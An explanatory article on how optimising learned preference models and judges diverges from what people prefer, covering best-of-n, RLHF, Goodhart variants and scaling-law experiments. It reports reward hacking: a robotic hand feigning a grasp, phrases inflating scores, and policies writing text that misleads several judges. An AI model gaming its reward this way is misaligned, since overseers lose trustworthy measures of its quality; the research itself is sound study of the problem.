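# Learned preference models as search targets: how optimising a proxy diverges from what people prefer

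## What a preference model is and how a search uses it

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people would choose. Developers show people pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train the network to predict those choices. The trained network takes a single output and returns a numerical score. It is often called a "reward model" because the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

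People build preference models because many goals are hard to define in writing. Nobody has a formula for a faithful summary, but most readers can say which of two they prefer. Developers have used preference models to train language models to summarise text, answer questions and act as general assistants (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

The policy is the system that chooses the words or actions, and the base policy is that system before anyone optimises it against a preference model. Search means any procedure that looks for high-scoring outputs, whether it picks among samples, trains a policy or plans ahead. The proxy score is the number that the search optimises. It stands in for the true score, an independent measure of what people wanted, such as their own verdict, a correct answer or the state of a simulator. Search often raises both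 scores at first. Overoptimisation begins when further search still raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

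P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent.

The network that computes r is typically a language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

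loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen answer already leads by three points costs about 0.05, while the same lead in the wrong direction costs about 3.05, so most of the pressure comes from pairs that the network still ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences of scores.

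The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. This is fairly harmless, since a search among answers to one prompt also uses only differences. A more serious problem is that the comparisons constrain the score only for the kinds of output that people compared. The network returns a number for any text, and for text unlike its training data that number is an extrapolation. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where the rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. Fitting a network to many such labels produces some answer to these questions, but the data provide no check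 on that answer far from the labelled pairs.

The formula also simplifies people's preferences. One number per output cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the formula treats disagreement about values the same way as a tired rater's mistake. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, reported that the best preference models at the time agreed with 60 to 75 per cent of held-out human choices. Some of the shortfall presumably came from disagreement among the raters, which no model could have removed. The labels can also fail to reflect what people wanted. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball instead of grasping it.

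### How a score steers a policy

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy, scores each with the preference model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the base policy, but the selected outputs have a different distribution, so the whole procedure counts as a separate policy.

How far has it moved? The standard measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new policy π and the base policy π₀:

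KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over outputs y from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which the new policy has made an output more likely. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that made each of its outputs e (about 2.7) times as likely as before would have a divergence of one nat.

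The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is usually given as log n − (n−1)/n. If u is the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output, that output wins only if the other n−1 draws all score below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs gives the formula. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the base policy.

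Strictly, the figure is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and gave a counterexample to the equality that earlier papers had assumed. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The argument above fails here because the same output appears repeatedly among the draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact for long texts, where repeats are rare.

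Training builds the preference into the policy itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the policy to maximise

average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base policy. This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, no shift of probability from one output to another can bring a gain, so r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

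π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base policy acts as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. The result is, in effect, the base policy conditioned on a high score from the preference model, even where that score is wrong. Gao and colleagues adopt this Bayesian interpretation from Tomasz Korbak and co-workers.

With a large β, the policy stays close to the base policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the base policy could produce. This restriction excludes very little for a language model, since the probability of an odd text may be, in Zhao's phrase, "astronomically small" but is seldom zero. A rare output becomes as likely as a common one when its score is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. At β = 0.05, an output a million times rarer needs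 a score only 0.69 higher.

In practice, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) searches for this optimum by sampling outputs rather than listing all possible texts. It scores the outputs, subtracts the penalty, adjusts the policy slightly and repeats. Although the policy picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, Lambert and Calandra point out that the preference model usually scores the completed sequence once, as though the whole answer were one action. Another method, direct preference optimisation, solves the formula above for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, so it needs no separate preference model. Zhao notes that this does not eliminate overoptimisation and only changes where the proxy appears.

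Search can also work on unfinished outputs. In a tree search, the policy proposes several next steps, a step scorer rates each partial result, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The step scorer may be a process reward model, which judges each step, or a value model, which predicts whether the work will end in success. Beam search and blockwise best-of-n both search unfinished outputs. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, while blockwise best-of-n picks the best of several candidate passages before starting the next. Beirami and colleagues say that the blockwise version generally reaches a similar balance of score against divergence with a tenth of the samples.

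The most ambitious form of search plans whole sequences of actions. A planner generates many candidate sequences and predicts where each would lead using a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It then uses the preference model to score each predicted trajectory, which consists of the actions and their predicted results, and carries out the sequence with the highest score. A plan may rank first by mistake, either because the dynamics model predicts an impossible result or because the preference model scores a possible one too highly.

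### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves that if the proxy score equals the true score, the exponential formula never lowers average quality, at any β. Average quality can fall only when the proxy score has errors, and Gans gives an example of this that is small enough to check by hand.

A base policy has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 60 per cent true score and 40 per cent a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the comparisons. The rare third output has a lot of that feature. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output ranks first, 0.02 ahead of the best.

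Gans gives the average true score as 0.743 under the base policy and 0.4 in the limit of ever stronger optimisation. The values in between follow from the formula.

| β | Probability of the third output | Mean proxy score | Mean true score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
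| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The true score rises to a peak of about 0.86 near β = 0.035, then falls, dropping below its starting value once β is less than about 0.008. Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once the second output has almost no probability left, further optimisation can raise the proxy score only by moving probability between the first and third outputs, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

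With best-of-n, the mean true score also rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. On these three outputs, it peaks at 0.84 with four samples, is below the base policy's with nineteen, and is 0.47 with a hundred. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of rise and fall in language models four years earlier.

This proxy looks good before the search begins. Its correlation with the true score is 0.88 across the base policy's outputs. It also correctly ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different outputs drawn from the base policy, well above the accuracies that Lambert and Calandra reported for real preference models. All its mistakes involve a single output that makes up one draw in fifty. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence about what a strong search will find, because an average over the base policy's outputs gives almost no weight to the output that the search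 eventually selects.

The example uses numbers chosen to illustrate the point. If the third output had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, there would have been no arc, and the policy would have settled on the best output however small β became. The arc depends on whether the scorer's errors change which output ranks first.

### Four ways a proxy fails

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

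- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track the wind well up to its design limit and read too low beyond it, so that readings near the top no longer predict the damage.
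- *Causal*: an action based on the proxy changes the relation between proxy and goal. Someone who sites windmills by a map of wind speeds, and builds enough of them, slows the wind that the map recorded.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different aims exploits the proxy. In a perhaps legendary case from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

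Regressional failure is unavoidable but comparatively mild. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score adds an average of Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true score. With equal variances, that is half a point. Under these assumptions the true score still rises on average, so a fall in true score needs another explanation, either a different noise distribution or a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a preference model may reward length itself, and the search will keep lengthening answers past the point where length helps.

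*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search grows stronger. Gans's third output fits this description, since the proxy tracks the truth for 98 per cent of what the base policy produces but fails at the maximum.

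Whether the causal type of failure can occur depends on the kind of search. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the term only to interventions. They treat selecting among existing cases on a mistaken causal theory as something that worsens the regressional or extremal problem, not as a separate failure. By that definition, best-of-n cannot fail causally because it only picks among finished answers, but an agent can if its actions alter the thing being measured. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a preference model that rewards length because length and quality share a cause such as informativeness. On the adversarial type, they thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a preference model deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models could.

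### Why long action sequences raise a question of their own

A trajectory's horizon is the number of steps in it, and the number of candidate trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with ten options at each step has 100 possible two-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons for their experiments, which cover at most 200,000 outputs.

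Written answers, like action plans, are long sequences with an enormous number of possibilities, but in best-of-n the base policy supplies the candidates. All n are therefore texts of a kind it ordinarily writes, and usually of the kind that people compared. A planner that searches over action sequences has no such filter unless someone builds one in. Picking the single best of 10²⁰ equally likely plans gives a KL divergence of 46 nats from random choice, compared with less than 6 nats from the base policy for best-of-1,000. The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues found that different kinds of search use KL divergence very differently, but the gap is large enough that the contrast still holds.

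If the scorer's errors were independent and normal, with the same spread for every plan, the largest error among N plans would be roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for a thousand plans and 9.6 for 10²⁰. Multiplying the number of candidates by 10¹⁷ would therefore less than triple the largest error. Long horizons are harder than this calculation implies because equal spread is implausible. People compare the trajectories that existing policies produce, and a plan at the top of an enormous ranking is likely to be unlike them. Zhao describes the same drift in trained language models, which move into regions where labels are scarce as optimisation proceeds. A single score for a whole trajectory also doesn't show which step earned it. Scoring each step solves this but gives the search more judgements to exploit, and errors may accumulate with the number of steps.

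A preference model that had learned what people care about might still rank unfamiliar plans correctly, and a longer horizon would then give the search more good plans to find. But a longer horizon also gives it more bad plans with high scores. Whether the search selects a good plan or a bad one depends on how the model's errors are distributed across sequences that nobody compared.

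## Choosing among samples: the experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

The rise and fall in Gans's example, which used invented numbers, had already appeared in an experiment with real readers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained a preference model on comparisons made by hired labellers, then used PPO to optimise the policies against it. Labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters.

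Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against the preference model by training policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' judgements diverged from the preference model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so that higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. One heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two policies the team finally used.

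Tests on specially constructed summaries found the kind of flaws a search could exploit. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger preference model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller preference model's score in about two cases out of three. The posts being summarised came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. Presumably the phrase was associated with good summaries in the many other forums where people do ask for advice.

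The same appendix shows how hard it is to measure the decline with human labellers. The larger preference model agreed with labellers on about 70 per cent of pairs from the base policy and 62 per cent of pairs from the optimised one. But the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, so some of the model's drop may only mean that the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart. Distinguishing a 52 per cent preference from an even split at two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons, and plotting a curve requires many such measurements.

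### A preference model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a preference model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for its InstructGPT models. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller preference models, the proxies, on these labels, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

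In these experiments, the proxy learned from a limited number of the gold model's choices, just as a proxy normally learns from a limited number of human choices. Unlike people, the gold model can easily score any number of new answers, and its scores are always consistent. Gao and colleagues set the base policy's average gold score to zero and measured in standard deviations, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation above that average.

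### Two curves and their peaks

The true score rose and then fell for both kinds of search, and a simple formula fitted each. Both use d = √KL in place of the KL divergence itself. For small changes to a policy the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With R for the true score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

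In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. They play similar roles in the other formula, but each method has its own fitted values, and one method's values cannot be used for the other.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. Its height there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak distance.

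The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. The gain falls back to zero at e times the peak distance.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are round numbers for illustration and not fitted values.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples drawn (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
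| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The peak comes at d = 2. I think the third row of such a table would be the most useful if a developer could see it. Someone who stopped at a thousand samples would have lost only 5 per cent of the peak gain and might mistake the dip for noise.

Past the peak, best-of-n loses its gain faster than reinforcement learning does. At c times its peak distance, best-of-n keeps a fraction c(2 − c) of its peak gain, while reinforcement learning keeps c(1 − log c), whatever the values of α and β. At two and a half times the peak divergence, best-of-n keeps 66 per cent and reinforcement learning keeps 86 per cent.

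A formula with two free constants can fit many curves, so a better test is whether it predicts new data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new true scores well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula to larger divergences, but they had already seen such data when they fixed its form. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point, but the alternative they tried with a finite slope extrapolated much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

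### What moved the peak

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

More comparisons helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. With 2,000, their loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 pairs four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, but training on 8,000 different pairs reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

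The size of the policy made less difference than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true score. They tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had likewise reported that human labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average proxy scores were equal,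 even though the PPO policy had diverged further.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty changed where training settled, but not the relation between divergence and true score. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would have. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in true score. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings. Whether limiting divergence protects the true score at all also depends on how rare the proxy's extreme errors are.

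One repair is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the proxy. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, adding up the reinforcement learning formula gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain from k rounds is βd log k. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds would also raise the highest attainable score tenfold, since each round could reach its own peak. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it on repeated rounds, and expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough.

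### How much improvement the data can support

The 2022 experiments left the effect of the amount of data without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one by treating the problem as a choice among random numbers. In their model each possible response has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. A developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the scores. The average gain in true score is then at most

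σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When that term is K, the policy cannot move far enough to make full use of the data. When it is the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not identify any better responses.

The half of the proof that concerns divergence starts from the base policy. Its choices are independent of the scores, so the score of its chosen response is an ordinary normal draw. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can change when one distribution replaces another. Applied to the score multiplied by a positive number t, it gives

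gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues had found by fitting curves, follows here from the normal distribution of the scores.

The other half of the argument depends on how many responses the data cover. M comparisons can include at most 2M different responses, and the data carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. Suppose the comparisons revealed the exact score of every response they included, which is more than they really reveal. About 2pM of those responses would be relevant to a given prompt, and the developer could do no better than choose the best of them, or an average response if none of them was better. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, and here N is 1 + 2pM because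 the average response counts as one more option.

This ceiling rises very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the gain is at most 4.5σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about a fifth. The matching divergence budgets are 9.9 and 14.5 nats. Extra data helps more when little of it applies to any one prompt. At p = 0.001, the same increase raises the ceiling from 2.5σ to 3.9σ.

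Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the number of comparisons M is large, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives a full ranking of that set. Random errors in the labels do not change the form of the law, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

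The theorem explains why the true score rises and then levels off, but it does not predict a fall. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, the proxy score of a response is its expected true score given the data. This proxy is right on average about whatever the policy selects, so optimising it harder cannot lower the true score on average. A trained network may not have this property, and any decline must come from the difference between the network and that proxy. Letting K grow in step with log(pM) is therefore a sensible way to avoid wasted effort, but it addresses overoptimisation only indirectly.

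Aouad and colleagues ran the experimental test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average true score that best-of-n reached at any n, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √(log M). With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the line accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80 per cent for a line against √M and 57 per cent for one against M.

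This is strong evidence that the gain grows slowly with data. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line against log M accounted for 99.0 per cent of the variation in the same test, and the two functions are nearly linearly related over this range of M. With error-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish it from log M for the smallest. When the experimenters randomly changed a third of the labels, the fits fell to around 95 per cent, and log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

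The close fit is a little surprising because the experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions. True scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were not normally distributed. More importantly, the test prompts were not in the training data, so every gain came from responses that appeared in no comparison. In the theorem, such responses bring the developer no gain. The networks must have generalised from one prompt to another, which the single number p represents only loosely. The work did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

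### More accurate judges, worse policies

Held-out accuracy measures how often a proxy judges comparisons correctly, but it gives little information about which mistakes the proxy makes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether accuracy is enough to choose a preference model. They used judges, which are language models that compare two outputs and write a verdict. Some judges wrote only the verdict, while others wrote out a chain of reasoning first.

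The task was creative writing. The gold judge, which stood in for human judgement, was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, which were used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories.

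Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, the current policy wrote two stories, the small judge compared them in both orders, and training made the winner more probable relative to the loser. The gold judge compared snapshots of the policy taken during training, and its verdicts gave each snapshot an Elo rating, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 per cent of comparisons. The table shows how far the best snapshot trained with a verdict-only judge led the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

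| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate type of judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Averaging each run's five best snapshots, to reduce the influence of a lucky peak, gave the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points.

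Some of the runs with reasoning judges clearly show overoptimisation. In one, where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies also peaked sooner under reasoning judges, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy compared with step 320 for the 4-billion one. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they measured the peak by divergence rather than training steps, so the findings do not directly conflict.

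More training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version saved after 300 steps agreed with the gold judge on 82.3 per cent of the fixed pairs, compared with 79.2 per cent for the version saved after 250 steps, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

Raychev and colleagues offer possible explanations for this, which they did not measure. The fixed test contains stories by people, while training uses stories by a policy that keeps changing, and a judge may be reliable on the first kind and poor on the second. Some mistakes also affect training more than others, because reversing a verdict changes the training update by an amount that depends on the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions, and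 an average can hide an entire class of failure.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the verdict-only judges learned by imitating the gold labels, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Each condition also had only one training run, so the intervals in the table reflect only the resampling of recorded comparisons, not variation between training runs. The most serious problem may be that the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model, from the same Qwen3 family and with the same kind of training as the verdict-only judges. If those judges shared its quirks, the policies trained against them would earn high gold ratings for reasons unrelated to story quality.

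A small check partly supports this worry. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared outputs from the best snapshots in two of the settings and preferred the verdict-only output in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of those settings, 94 per cent of the verdict-only policy's stories opened with the same line. The gap between accuracy and usefulness in training is well supported when measured by the gold judge, but the claim that readers would prefer the resulting stories is not.

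An earlier experiment reached the opposite ranking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with verdict-only judges showed the usual rise and fall in gold scores, while policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. A difference in how the judges were trained may explain the disagreement. Their reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without that stage was not enough to produce the benefit. In the story-writing experiment, the gold judge wrote no reasoning, so the reasoning judges could not be trained this way.

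But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy had earned its high gold scores through a systematic pattern of text that misled the gold judge, rather than better answers. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90 per cent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Based on the scores alone, the experiment would have looked like a success for reasoning judges.

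### What a learned stand-in can show about people

A gold model is good for studying one kind of error, the kind a proxy makes because it is small or was trained on few comparisons. The experimenter can vary size and data separately and measure the result with almost no noise. Stiennon and colleagues saw a rise and fall with human labellers, which suggests that the general shape carries over to people. Their result is much weaker evidence for any particular coefficient or safe number of nats, since those depend on the gold model as well as the proxy.

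Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main omission in their experiments, which measure how far the proxy diverges from the gold model but not how far the gold model diverges from what people want. One of their examples shows the second gap. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole answer the best of the three, although most people would say the right answer was "A sponge".

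Such an experiment cannot detect errors that the proxy and gold model share, because both scores rise together. Shared errors are more likely when the two models have a common origin. The proxies and gold model of 2022 were both GPT-3 models, and those in the story-writing experiment were both Qwen3 models. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the two roles, as did Liu and colleagues, who wanted to avoid bias. Their result shows that separate families are not enough, since a policy can produce text that misleads several judges at once. A steady rise in gold score is therefore poor evidence that no overoptimisation has occurred, although a fall is good evidence that it has.

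If a task has known answers, an experimenter can use those answers instead of the gold model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* does this in a control experiment.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that a policy with 1.5 billion parameters showed no gain in accuracy when it trained on a judge's verdicts. The judge once accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When the same recipe used the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the policy was able to learn and the judge's reward had prevented it. A smaller policy showed no detectable gain under either reward. Without the true-answer control, the judge's reward would have seemed to cause that failure too. Summaries and stories have no answer key, so the only comparable check is to go back and ask people.

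## When limiting the policy's movement fails: rare errors with extreme scores

A KL penalty prevents overoptimisation only if the policy must diverge far from the base policy to produce outputs with inflated scores. The divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs, so an output that appears once in a thousand answers adds little to it, even if the base policy would almost never have written it. The same output can add a great deal to the average proxy score if its score is extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a policy can exploit this.

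The proxy score can be written as the true score plus an error. Whether limiting the policy's movement works depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the chance of an error above x falls as x grows. If that chance falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, the error is heavy-tailed. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### Ten points for a hundredth of a nat

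Suppose the base policy has an average proxy score of 0 and someone wants an average of 10. One way is to leave the policy alone 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce an output that scores 10,000. If p = 0.001 is the new probability of that output and q is its probability under the base policy, the cost is

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q))

The second term is about −0.001. If q is 10⁻⁸, the first term is 0.001 × log(100,000), and the total is about 0.01 nats. If q is e^(−10,000), the total is about 10 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling. The divergence does not depend on the extreme output's true score. If that score is ordinary, the average true score does not change.

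A policy can also produce a rarer output with a higher score s, and it needs to do so only 10/s of the time. The table compares two rules for how quickly such outputs become rarer under the base policy as s increases.

| Score s of the rare output | How often the new policy produces it | KL if q = 1/s² (nats) | KL if q = e^(−s) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
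| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

Under the power law, the cost of the same ten points falls towards zero. Under the exponential rule it does not.

The general proof applies this idea to every output scoring above a threshold t. It raises their total probability to c/t, where c is any desired gain in average score, and scales down the probability of everything else. The average rises by at least about c, since each of these outputs scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t increases. For any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy therefore reaches that score within the limit.

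When a score has a light tail, a finite budget allows only a finite gain in that score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. If the true score is light-tailed but the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a tiny budget therefore keeps the true score near its starting level while the proxy score can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

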